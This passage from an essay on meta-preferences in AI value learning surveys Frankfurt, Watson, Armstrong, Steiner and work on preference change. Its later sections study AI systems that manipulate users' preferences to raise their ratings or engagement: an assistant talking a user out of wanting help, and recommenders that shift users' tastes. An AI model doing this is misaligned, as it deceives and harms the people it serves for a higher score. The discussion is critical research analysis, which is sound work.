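Armstrong moved on to a related problem. In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, he describes his work at the company Aligned AI on "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where its usual features no longer occur together. In one test, an AI system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It is then shown smiling people labelled "sad", and has to detect that its goal could have been to classify either the faces or the words.

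A disavowal can also become ambiguous when new options appear. Before sugar substitutes existed, wanting less sweetness and wanting less sugar were nearly the same, so a woman in 1850 who wished she didn't have a sweet tooth had no need to say which she meant. A system serving someone with the same wish today would need to know.

Meta-preferences play a smaller role in this later work. Armstrong suggests that a system could choose between possible extensions of a person's values partly by how well they fit her meta-preferences. She would presumably object to an extension in which her values suddenly reversed on an arbitrary date, and the system could count that against it. He thinks this choice is easier than getting the right extension onto the list of candidates. A system that considered only "she wants sugar" and "she wants to avoid sugar" would be wrong whichever it chose, because she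 wants the craving not to count.

He had become less committed on the question that separates the two rules. He told the interviewer that a system could start from ordinary values and try to fit them within the person's meta-preferences, or start from the meta-preferences and extend the ordinary values to meet them. He listed these among several options and said that "we don't really know which ones will be better".

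*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argues that a safe system must be able to extend people's values to new circumstances. Its example is death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police robot that used this definition today would arrest heart surgeons. The primer doesn't discuss meta-preferences at all, including what a system should do about values that people would rather not have, although two of its co-authors, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, had written about guilty pleasures and unwanted dislikes a year earlier.

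## Why a higher-order preference should win, and where the levels stop

Under both of Armstrong's rules, the woman's wish to be free of her craving can reduce the weight of the craving, but not the other way around. This asymmetry needs a justification, even though most people would find it natural, because the wish and the craving are both things she wants. A designer who can't explain why the wish has authority over the craving will struggle to say how much authority it should have.

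### One more desire among the others

On Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to abstain because he has a second-order volition in its favour. Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding one to a conflict merely increases "the number of contenders". The addict might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, in which case he would be a wanton about them. A third-order desire could settle the matter, but only if he cared about that desire.

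The blog post *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008) describes a related puzzle for any scheme that uses weights. Suppose the woman wants to lose her craving only because sugar is bad for her health. Her wish is then a means to an end, so it should be exactly as strong as her concern for her health. But she would also enjoy biscuits more if she cared less about her health, which gives her a reason to want to care less.

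Suppose the craving has a weight of 40 and the concern for health has a weight of 25. The wish to lose the craving takes its weight of 25 from the concern for health, and the wish to lose that concern takes its weight of 40 from the craving. Applying both wishes leaves the craving at 15 and the concern at 0, so she gets the biscuit, as she would without any recorded meta-preferences. A system that recorded only the more respectable wish, to lose the craving, would give her the apple, by 25 to 15, but only because it had counted her concern for health twice.

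The post suggests that a wish can depend on another desire without inheriting its strength. She may want to lose the craving only as long as she cares about her health, but want to lose it much more than her concern for health alone would explain. According to the post, a better explanation is that she judges health to be better than sugar, and the wish comes from that judgement. Watson's view is similar.

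### Deciding that the matter is closed

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In a 1971 passage that Watson quotes, Frankfurt says that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" prevent someone from seeking approval for every desire at the next level up. He argued that a person can end the series by making a decisive commitment, which "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. Watson called this arbitrary, since refusing to go any higher doesn't explain why the stopping point has authority.

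Frankfurt later compared such a commitment to checking a sum. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone who has added the same figures several times may decide that no more checking is warranted, without necessarily judging that another check wouldn't find an error. This makes stopping look more reasonable. However, the sum has a right answer whether or not anyone stops, and each check makes it more likely that the person has found it. It is less clear what the woman's verdict on her sweet tooth could be right or wrong about. Frankfurt's best candidate is what she actually cares about, which he treats as a matter of fact in his later work.

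In later versions of the theory, a higher-order desire represents a person's own view if she is satisfied with it. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, explain satisfaction as having no aversion to the desire at any higher level. She therefore only has to lack objections, rather than approve of the desire, then of her approval, and so on forever. This would suit a value learner, which could look for objections and stop when it found none. But a person may have no objection because she is tired, or because the question has never occurred to her. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the satisfaction account fails because it still rests on the person's own attitudes to her desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction as Frankfurt's successive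 attempts to stop the regress, and questions how far he succeeded.

Some people never reach a settled view. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, imagines someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt thought that a severe enough conflict of this kind "destroys him as a person". Milder cases are surely common. The woman might want to be free of her sweet tooth and also want to be someone who enjoys food without fuss. Frankfurt's theory gives no verdict in her case until she settles the conflict, so a system that followed it would have to report that there is no verdict yet.

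Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, defend second-order desires on different grounds. Drawing on the Stoics, they argue that a second-order will is a disposition that people build through years of practice and have to different degrees. This helps explain how a wish can gain control over a craving, but not why it should, since someone could train himself just as patiently to suppress his kindness.

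### No weight at all

Frankfurt and Watson, unlike Armstrong, hold that a desire a person fully rejects has no place among that person's priorities. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that merely having a desire doesn't give a person a reason to satisfy it. "What it gives him is a problem." He can accept the desire, which gives it some place among his priorities, however low, or reject it, which gives it none.

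Frankfurt's example is a father who feels a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill a son he loves. It would be absurd to say that this desire gives him a weak reason to kill his son, which stronger reasons outweigh. Watson makes the same point about a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He also compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex is good but celibacy is better, so he gives up something he values. The other sees his sexual inclinations as the work of the devil, so from his point of view abstaining involves no loss.

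Under Armstrong's averaging rule, a single opposing meta-preference could reduce the weight of the woman's craving by at most half. Frankfurt and Watson would presumably say that a desire she fully rejects should have zero weight. A small positive weight would describe a different attitude, that of the man who thinks sex is good but celibacy better, rather than cautiously estimate hers. But Watson also suspects that people almost always see some value in what they desire. If she admits that biscuits are worth having because they taste nice, a reduced weight may describe her attitude quite well.

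Frankfurt's later account also covers the many tastes that people never judge. He thinks people accept their own desires by default, usually without noticing, and that even weary resignation counts as acceptance. A preference for window seats can therefore count without the person's approval.

Sayre-McCord and Smith object that a person can't always disown a desire by disapproving of it. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to drink to have no effect, but the desire may still be central to who she is, and she would be disingenuous to deny it. They propose that, in one important sense, a desire belongs to someone if it is robust, meaning that it tends to survive experience, new information and reflection. Robustness is separate from strength, since a person might be desperate for a particular holiday one week and have forgotten about it the next.

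Designers might find robustness attractive because a long record of behaviour would contain a lot of evidence about it. By this standard, though, a thirty-year smoker's desire for cigarettes is about as much his own as a desire can be. Sayre-McCord and Smith separate the question of which desires are a person's own from the question of which desires should be her own if she is to be free. A machine deciding whether to buy the smoker cigarettes needs an answer to the second question.

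Sayre-McCord and Smith also discuss a proposal by the philosopher Michael Bratman that would be easier to turn into a question for a user. On his view, a desire is a person's own if she has a policy of treating it as a reason when she decides what to do. A system could ask the woman whether, when she plans her afternoon, she treats the fact that she will want a biscuit as a reason to buy some. They doubt that such a policy is enough, because she might follow it while believing that the desire gives her no real reason.

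### Valuing instead of ranking

Watson thinks the important distinction is between valuing something and desiring it. To value something is to think it good or worthwhile. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good and defensible life. People usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. If the woman judges that an afternoon without biscuits is better, she will also want that judgement to prevail over her craving. This wish has authority because it rests on her judgement, without which it would be just another urge.

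Many wishes about desires are probably of that kind. Watson points out that people can be as alienated from their consciences as from their appetites. A person taught that divorce is always wrong may recoil from it while seeing no reason to stay married. Someone with a puritan upbringing may feel inhibited about sexual pleasures they consider worthwhile.

The woman's faint feeling that she ought to be more serious could have a similar origin. Suppose her parents taught her that loud laughter was vulgar, and she still winces when she hears herself laugh, although she would never defend the idea. A system that treated the wince as a meta-preference would give less weight to a taste she values. Ranking attitudes by level fails here because her disapproval is at a higher level than her pleasure but is less justified.

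To avoid this mistake, the system would have to distinguish her judgements from her training. Watson offers limited help, conceding that it won't be easy to separate valuing from desiring by behaviour. People often express trained attitudes in the language of judgement, as in "divorce is wicked", and feel guilty when they act against them. A strong desire can also temporarily influence a person's judgement, so that she sincerely calls something worthwhile and later regrets having thought so.

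His account does explain why she would refuse a pill that removed her love of jokes. People value some activities only because they have an appetite for them. Watson imagines a life without hunger, in which people get their nourishment from tasteless capsules. Most people would feel uncomfortable about that, because they think it is good to have an appetite for food and to indulge it. She may think the same about finding things funny, and so want to keep her sense of humour even though comedies would be worthless to her without it.

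Valuing also has limits as a test. According to the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt held in a reply to Watson that a person can identify with a desire without approving of it, even while thinking it trivial. The woman who contentedly eats one ice cream a week may have no view about whether ice cream is part of a good life, so a system that counted only what she valued might never bring her any.

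In *Dispositional theories of value*, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. In his theory, something is a value if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. The theory stops at the second level and doesn't need a separate faculty of judgement. However, it leaves open who "we" are and which conditions are ideal, and Lewis lists both among the questions it has to answer. He also admits that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if people had been disposed differently.

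Watson's objection also applies to Lewis, though less forcefully. Lewis's ideal conditions give a second-order desire some of its authority, because a desire that survives them has passed a test. But a system could apply the same test to her ordinary desires by asking how much she would want biscuits under ideal conditions. If she would still want biscuits, and would still want not to want them, the test doesn't determine which desire should win.

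### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery on a raft. As they approach what they think is free territory, Huck's conscience torments him because he believes he is robbing Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

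In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) notes that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Huck has arguments about property, gratitude and what Jim's owner has done to deserve losing him. Only his sympathy for Jim counts against this, and he regards it as a lack of backbone. A system that always favoured the higher-order attitude would discount that sympathy and help him turn Jim in. Favouring the stronger attitude would save Jim, but it would also put a strong craving ahead of the wish to be rid of it. Watson's distinction doesn't help much either, because Huck judges that returning Jim is right.

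Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who also felt a conflict between sympathy and what he took to be his duty. Himmler told SS generals that they should go through with mass murder without losing their human feelings. He suffered nausea and stomach convulsions himself, but he followed his principles. Bennett concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies and revise the principles if the conflict becomes intolerable. But he won't give his sympathies "a blank cheque". A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor should probably hand the child over anyway, and principles can also help people behave decently when they feel mean or depressed.

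Bennett thinks feelings and principles can correct each other. But a synthesis that starts with the highest meta-preferences and works down has no step at which a feeling could correct a principle.

Sympathy may be a poor check, however. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that Huck's principles shape his sympathies. When Jim talks about rescuing his children, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns them and not for the children. Huck also goes along with Tom Sawyer's plan to turn Jim's rescue into an adventure, which drags on for three weeks. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, and when Jim damages his teeth on it, Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Clarke thinks Huck needed to deliberate more about right and wrong rather than rely on his feelings.

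A system that predicted that Huck would disavow his sympathy for Jim would be right, but acting on that prediction would cause harm. Armstrong's 2019 procedure allows outcomes like this in principle, just as it could give a bigot a bigoted reward function. To protect Jim in every case, a system would need a moral requirement that doesn't come from Huck's preferences.

### Levels that never settle

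Even if higher-order preferences should win, there may be no highest one. In a passage reproduced in *Stanovich on CEV*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich describes John, a smoker who would prefer to prefer not to smoke. When John examines this wish, he may find that it matters more to him than smoking does. With this third-order judgement he ratifies the wish, which may lead him to join a programme or avoid smoky bars. If he finds instead that smoking matters more, he probably won't do much about his smoking, and his wish to change may fade.

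Suppose each of the woman's attitudes opposes the one below it. She disapproves of her craving, but then decides that she is too hard on herself and wishes she didn't disapprove. A week later she suspects that this was an excuse. Then she decides that looking for excuses everywhere is the same harshness she wanted to be rid of.

A system could start with the highest-level attitude and work down, subtracting what remains of each attitude from the weight of the one below. The table shows how much of the craving remains in two cases, one where all her attitudes have a weight of 40 and one where each has half the weight of the one below it.

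| Levels counted, including the craving | Craving left, equal weights | Craving left, halving weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 40 | 27.5 |

With equal weights, the craving counts fully if the number of levels is odd and not at all if it is even, so the result never converges, however many levels you add. If the weight halves at each level, each new level changes the result less, and the craving's value converges to about 26.7.

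Charlie Steiner, who works on value learning, has described two general ways to deal with an endless series of levels. The one he prefers is to treat higher-order preferences as corrections to ordinary ones, and to find a scheme in which the corrections quickly become small. The column of halving weights is a simple case. This approach also lets a system represent different levels in different ways, because it doesn't have to use a single model of the person for every question.

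The corrections shrink only if higher-order attitudes have less influence, and the result depends on how quickly that influence falls. If each attitude had 90% of the weight of the one below, the craving would eventually settle at about 21, but it would be at 7 after four levels and 33 after five. Nobody seems to have measured how fast people's attitudes weaken from level to level. The final figure also may not match anything she thinks. In the halving case, she keeps two-thirds of the craving, although in some moods she wants to keep all of it and in others she wants to lose it entirely.

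### Attitudes that approve of themselves

Steiner's other option relies on the same mind producing all the levels. A person uses her standards to judge her desires, and also to judge the standards themselves. A system would look for a fixed point instead of climbing the levels one at a time. A fixed point is a set of attitudes that stays the same when the person judges it by the standards it contains. Ideally, it would also agree with ordinary human judgement in easy cases.

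Reflection may have several fixed points. A strict person may condemn idle laughter and, by those same strict standards, approve of being strict, while an easygoing person may enjoy the laughter and see nothing wrong with being easygoing. If the woman is a bit of both, reflection could lead her to either, depending on her mood when she starts. The person who has swallowed Yudkowsky and Soares's pill and loves tiny titanium cubes is also at a fixed point.

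Steiner's short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* compares changing one's own preferences to water flowing downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which stands for someone still recognisably human, with some updated preferences and perhaps a little more consistency. Or it may run into a river and out to the ocean, where many very different people would all end up the same, with almost nothing of the original person left. The water comes to rest in both places, so the system has to stay close to where the person started as well as reach a fixed point.

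"Close" is hard to define here. Steiner points out that people can change their preferences in sudden jumps, and one short jump might land someone in the ocean. A richer representation of preferences might help, much as a neural network can turn a picture of one face into another through intermediate pictures that all look like faces. Steiner thinks this is plausible but expects to keep finding problems with it.

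### Borrowing an idea of self-improvement

A system might not need to work through the levels. Most people can say what a friend would do if he were a better person, without imagining years of moral growth, because they already have an idea of what being better involves. Steiner suggests that an AI model could do the same. A model that has learned to predict what people say and do may have one internal representation of what people want and another of what they would want if they were more like the people they wish to be. When prompted for the second, the model would draw on a learned concept of self-improvement without having to simulate reflection.

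This is quick, and current language models can already answer such questions, but their answers would be based on what people commonly think about improvement rather than on where this person's reflection would lead. If people write more about giving up sugar than about being glad to like it, the answer may be right for the woman with the craving but wrong for the woman with her weekly ice cream. If a model had learned what self-improvement meant from Huck's neighbours, its answer would have been that Huck should turn Jim in. Steiner also worries that a model's concepts may not match human ones.

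Similar wording appears in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, an AI system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed sufficiently. The quoted phrase makes meta-preferences part of the goal. If the woman wishes she didn't crave sugar, the system should consult a version of her who doesn't. Yudkowsky also wanted people's own wishes to determine how the system extrapolated, which adds another level.

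The conditions can conflict. If Huck knew more, he might realise that nobody can own Jim, but if he were more the person he wished he were, he would have had the nerve to hand Jim over. A system that corrected Huck's beliefs before consulting his wishes about himself might protect Jim, while one that consulted the wishes first might not. The phrase about the people we wished we were also doesn't distinguish wishes that came from good judgement from those that came from shame or a bad upbringing.

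### Do people have that many levels?

The endless series may be a problem for philosophers but not for most people. Few people could say what they think about their disapproval of their cravings. When two of their values conflict, many seem to go by feeling or by what their friends think rather than by a principle about which value should win. Some people who discuss value learning doubt that most humans have any preferences beyond the second level. Stanovich, citing earlier philosophical work, thinks the realistic limit for most people is higher, at three levels above ordinary desires, at least outside social matters.

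If so, a designer could stop where the person stops. This would end the infinite regress but leave unanswered Watson's question about why the higher level should win. It would also make the result depend on how far each person happened to have thought. With equal weights, the woman's craving disappears if she disapproves of it and has thought no further, but returns in full if she has once wished that she didn't disapprove.

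A system that relied on brief hypothetical questions, as Armstrong's would, could easily go beyond a person's real views. Almost anyone will answer if asked whether they approve of disapproving of their own strictness, but the question may shape the answer more than any attitude they had before. Steiner writes in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* that more steps of meta-reasoning would make an untrusted AI system less trustworthy, because people often say things about such reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine implemented them.

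Stanovich recommends that we stop treating any level as the person's true self. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing a boat at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others, which may also be rotten. Similarly, a person can use her wish to be healthy to criticise her craving, and her enjoyment of food to criticise an overly strict idea of health. Stanovich warns that this might fail, since higher-order judgements can come from harmful ideas picked up from other people. The boat seems to describe careful human thought more accurately than a ladder does, but it gives a programmer less to work with because it doesn't specify which preferences to rely on first.

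### Preferences that refer to themselves

Some preferences don't belong on any particular level. Suppose the woman's disciplined and spontaneous sides disapprove of each other, so neither is above the other. If each side starts with a weight of 40 and loses the other's remaining weight, any two remaining weights that add up to 40 are consistent. She could be entirely disciplined, entirely spontaneous or anything in between. Armstrong's averaging rule would give each side 20, which is a sensible compromise but isn't based on anything she thinks.

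A single preference can also undermine itself. Someone who dislikes introspection might say, "I don't want any of my preferences about my preferences to count." This is itself a preference about her preferences. If the system obeys it, the remark doesn't count, so the system no longer has a reason to ignore her other meta-preferences. If the system ignores it, it overrides a clear instruction. Mathematically, the remark could keep half its weight, because it would then cancel half of itself and leave the other half. But she probably meant to exempt the remark itself, and a sensible listener would take it that way.

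A person who rejects any verdict on her desires because a machine gave it is a harder case. Steiner's smoking example comes close to this. Saying that a smoker wants to quit might mean that he would take a pill that stopped him smoking. It might mean that he has certain feelings about quitting and talks in certain ways. Or it might mean that, if he were helping to train a superhuman AI, he would try to change its code so that it didn't treat smoking as one of his real preferences. Steiner thinks these meanings share a pattern but no essence. One can also be true without the others. A smoker might refuse the pill because he still enjoys the occasional cigarette, but edit the code because he doesn't want a powerful machine encouraging him to smoke.

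The smoker who edits the code wants a different verdict, but someone else might object to having a machine judge her desires at all. If she is worried that it will make mistakes, better evidence might reassure her. If she thinks that only she should decide which of her desires count, a system could respect that by not disclosing its predictions and by asking her before acting on them. It would still need information about which decisions she wanted to make herself, since she might not want to be asked about every small choice, such as whether to have a biscuit.

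A true contrarian who saw the system's predictions about which of her desires she endorses would always take the opposite view. If it predicted that she loved her sense of humour, she would decide to get rid of it. No prediction she saw could be correct, although it might accurately describe what she would have thought if she hadn't seen it.

Armstrong's procedure could treat her rejection as one more preference about how to combine preferences and weigh it against the others. But she was objecting to the procedure's authority to decide how preferences should be combined.

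## When the learner changes the preferences it is learning

Although a contrarian's desires move away from whatever a system predicts, most people's can move towards it when they use the system every day. The system can then improve its predictions by making people more predictable. Ashton and Franklin write that when a recommender keeps learning from the same users, it becomes hard to know whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has trained them to behave in ways that raise its score.

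A system can change the preferences it is learning without anyone intending it. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. Many meta-preferences are presumably weak or uncertain too. If a system guesses that a man disavows his desire for biscuits and gets him to choose apples for a month, he may really disavow that desire by the end, and the guess will look correct.

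### Help or persuasion

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing people's health worries achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and is truly satisfied.

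The same thing could happen to the woman who craves sugar and wishes she didn't. Suppose that she rates each month out of ten when it ends, and that the system's only goal is a high rating. It can help her by keeping biscuits out of her way. Or it can bring her biscuits and tell her every day that there is nothing wrong with a sweet tooth, until she agrees. Here are some illustrative ratings:

| What the system does | Her rating if she still disavows the craving | Her rating if she has come to accept it |
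|---|---|---|
| Helps | 7 | 4 |
| Persuades | 2 | 9 |
| Nothing | 4 | 6 |

If the system helps her, she still disavows the craving at the end of the month and rates the system 7. If it persuades her to stop disavowing the craving, she rates it 9, so a system that seeks the highest rating will try to persuade her. Even if failed attempts earn a 2, persuasion gets a higher average rating than helping if it works more than five times in seven.

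She likes biscuits as much as before, but the system has changed her meta-preference, so she now feels righteous rather than guilty about enjoying them. If it then checks whether she endorses her taste for sugar, she will say that she does.

She may be better off. If she had been tormenting herself over two biscuits a day, a good friend might have told her the same thing, and the ratings are equally consistent with that story. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about one of their examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make the AI's influence seem desirable. They conclude that the mathematical structure of a situation may not be enough to determine which evaluation a system should use.

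### Which version of her decides

Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function to evaluate everything that happens. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because the system's actions can change θ as well as the world, its designers have to specify which θ to use when evaluating each event. The paper compares eight ways of doing so.

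The table shows the results of applying them to the ratings above, assuming that she would keep disavowing the craving if left alone or helped, and that persuasion takes a month to work.

| Whose evaluation counts | What the system does | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the end | Persuades | Rewards any influence that leaves her satisfied |
| Hers at each moment | Persuades, if it plans at least four months ahead | Makes influence worthwhile over long periods |
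| Hers at each moment, looking only one month ahead | Helps | Ignores later costs, as clickbait does |
| Hers at the start | Helps | Can trap her in her present attitudes |
| Hers as it would develop without the system | Helps | Ignores improvements she could make only with the system |
| Hers at each moment, with no influence on her preferences allowed | Helps | Often leaves the system with nothing useful to do |
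| A version the designers select | Depends on the version | Requires the designers to know which version is right |
| Every version she could become | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

The four-month figure comes from adding up her ratings as she gives them. She rates persuasion 2 in the first month and 9 in each later month, and she rates help 7 every month. Help leads 21 to 20 after three months, and persuasion leads 29 to 28 after four. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting in which the system can change a person's reward function once and for all. If the change would raise the person's average reward per step, a system that plans far enough ahead will make it, however much reward is lost at first.

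One solution is for the system to go by her attitudes at the start, which gives it no direct reason to change them. But this would also hold her to attitudes she might have outgrown, such as her faint feeling that she ought to be more serious. It also doesn't always stop a system from influencing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't trying to become one. His assistant could motivate him to try, but he would then hate the life. If the assistant went by his original ambition, it would turn him into a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

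The last rule in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows a system to act only if every version of the person would prefer that action to having no system. As she is now, the woman would rather be left alone than persuaded, by 4 to 2. If she had come to accept her craving, she would rather be left alone than helped, by 6 to 4. The system can therefore do nothing for her, although she has asked for help. The researchers acknowledge that their rule is often this restrictive.

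They also acknowledge that their model represents meta-preferences only indirectly. Each reward function evaluates what happens to the person but can't directly evaluate the change from one reward function to another. The woman could give a month of persuasion a low rating, but she couldn't separately state that she objects to being talked out of her view.

### Penalising change

Two years earlier, three of the same researchers and a colleague had tried to discourage influence without deciding which changes were bad. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give designers a way to test a recommender before releasing it:

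1. Using records of what users saw and chose, they train a model to estimate people's preferences and predict how these will change.
2. They use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would develop with a new recommender.
3. They compare the result with two "safe" baselines. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the recommender picked items at random, which the researchers call "natural" change.
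4. They train the recommender to choose items that people would value under all three sets of preferences: the ones it produces and the two baselines.

They tested this on simulated users who chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them towards those tastes. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement did move users' tastes in this way. The table shows the total value users placed on its choices over each simulated session, and the total they would have placed on the same choices with the baseline preferences.

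| Preferences used to value the choices | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, users were pleased with items that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommender predictably did better on the two baselines, because the researchers trained it to. More usefully, the penalty still worked when they trained the recommender on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users themselves, as a company would have to do in practice. But the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they caution that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

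The method would also probably miss the persuasion in the sugar example. The model represents a preference as a score for each item, such as a video or a biscuit. A recommender could change what people think of their own tastes without changing the tastes themselves. After a month of persuasion, the woman likes biscuits as much as she did before, so there might be little change to penalise.

### Changes people want

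Ashton and Franklin object that a penalty on change treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. A recommender that avoided changing the mushroom-hater's tastes would leave him with a dislike he wants to lose. They see promise in penalising the wrong kind of change, but not in using random recommendations to define the right kind. They argue that knowing a recommender caused a change isn't enough to tell whether it was welcome, which only the person's meta-preferences can show.

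People also care how their preferences change, and Ashton and Franklin call these attitudes preference-change preferences. The mushroom-hater might be happy to acquire the taste from a cookery course but not from months of hidden prompts, even if he ended up liking mushrooms just as much. Franklin and colleagues distinguish learning and deliberately shaping one's own character, which people generally accept, from manipulation and induced addiction. They cite an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the preferences it produced. But openness may not be enough, because Ashton and Franklin think that someone can be manipulated while knowing exactly what is going on.

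They propose that a recommender ask for consent. If it could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could tell the user before showing it, much as a film rating warns viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone who learned that the system had classified them as a fan of 1970s musicals could say whether this was right, and if it wasn't, the system could treat the viewing that led to the inference as an anomaly.

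Asking for consent would work well in the sugar example. If the system said, "I could keep telling you that your sweet tooth is fine, and in a month you would probably agree," the woman would presumably decline. The mushroom-hater would accept a similar offer about mushrooms. Asking would be harder when a change comes from a thousand videos, each with an effect too small to mention. The system would have to forecast the total effect and ask about that, and people may struggle to judge an offer to become someone with different tastes.

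Ashton and Franklin concede that requiring consent wouldn't end manipulation, because a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change the user's preferences with permission. It might spend a month showing the woman stories about people who became happier once they stopped trying to control their appetites, before making its offer. Ashton and Franklin don't know how easy this would be. Preventing it would require the system to also ask before doing anything likely to affect her willingness to consent, which could include most of what it shows her.

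### Forecasting what people will accept

Armstrong's 2018 scheme accepts that values change and tries to anticipate the changes. Instead of the weight a value has now, it uses a forecast. For one possible future, h, the forecast weight of a value v is

w∞(v, h) = ∫ γᵗ w(v, t, h) dt ÷ ∫ γᵗ dt

where w(v, t, h) is the weight the person will give the value at time t, and γ makes later times count for less. With Armstrong's suggested γ of 0.999 per day, about half of the result depends on the first 690 days. The system then averages over possible futures according to their probability.

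The forecast is meant to correct mistakes. People often want to be slim because they expect it to make them happier or raise their status. If someone would find, after getting slim, that it had done neither, the forecast gives slimness a low weight now, which spares them the disappointment.

However, the system partly shapes the future, so it could raise or lower a value's forecast weight by changing the person. Armstrong therefore counts only futures in which the person forms an opinion about the value and her values develop "naturally", without undue influence from the AI. He called it vitally important to define these futures exactly, but left that for later.

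Suppose the woman's wish to lose her craving has three equally likely futures. In one, a health scare raises the wish's weight to 80. In another, she makes some easygoing friends and the weight falls to 20. In the third, the system talks her out of the wish and the weight falls to 0. The average weight is about 33 if all three futures count, and 50 if the third doesn't.

Excluding the third future seems right if the system wore her down. But the system might have told her, truthfully, that two biscuits a day would do her no harm. A ban on all influence by the system would exclude that future too, although she would probably want to know this. The ban would still allow futures in which years of biscuit advertising had changed her mind, because that influence did not come from the system.

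Her meta-preferences might help determine which influences are undue, but this is circular, because the forecast is supposed to determine how much her meta-preferences count. We also can't assume that everyone prefers calm, well-informed reflection. Franklin and colleagues point out that preferring conditions such as full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think is itself a meta-preference, and that some people may feel their true preferences emerge at more emotional moments.

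Predicting future preferences can also work against people whom nobody has manipulated. Armstrong imagines a person who wants to slim down and sees himself as disciplined. The AI predicts that he will find dieting unpleasant, give up, and come to accept his foibles, so it gives his wish a low weight from the start. That may be kind to a dieter, but an unwilling addict may also eventually give up and accept his addiction. If the system predicted this, it would treat the prediction as a reason not to help him now.

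Averaging also fails if the woman's wish is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 10, because the system uses 5, which will be wrong in both cases. Armstrong notes that if she also wants to agree with the system about what her values are, this preference would give the system a motive to manipulate her into having the weight it had calculated.

### Judging from the end

*Constructive Alignment* treats some influence as inevitable and tries to limit it. A system may pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing only by means that satisfy five constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, is a limit on

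J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

The paper measures regret as D_refl, the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events τ, judged from her preference state θ_T at the final time T.

The paper doesn't specify how to measure dissatisfaction. A simple measure would be the woman's highest rating of any option minus her rating of what happened. If the system helps her, she still disavows the craving at the end and prefers help to persuasion or nothing, so her dissatisfaction is 0. If the system persuades her, she ends up preferring persuasion, so her dissatisfaction is again 0. If it does nothing, her dissatisfaction is 7 − 4 = 3. The constraint can rule out neglecting her, but it doesn't distinguish helping her from talking her out of wanting help, because she judges from a state the system produced.

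The other four constraints might make up for this:

| Constraint | What it limits | Effect on the persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict over time between a person's urges, goals, identity and values | Favours it, because she stops objecting to her craving |
| Bounded influence | How far her preferences move from where they would otherwise have been | Forbids it if the limit is tight enough |
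| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences | Forbids it only if it makes her beliefs less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Closing off her options while the system is unsure what she wants | May forbid it if she would find it hard to change back |

Inner coherence is meant to keep people's immediate goals in line with their deeper commitments. But its formula only adds up the disagreement between the two, so removing a commitment lowers the total as effectively as removing the urge that conflicts with it. Helping the woman would leave her with both the craving and her objection to it, so the disagreement would remain.

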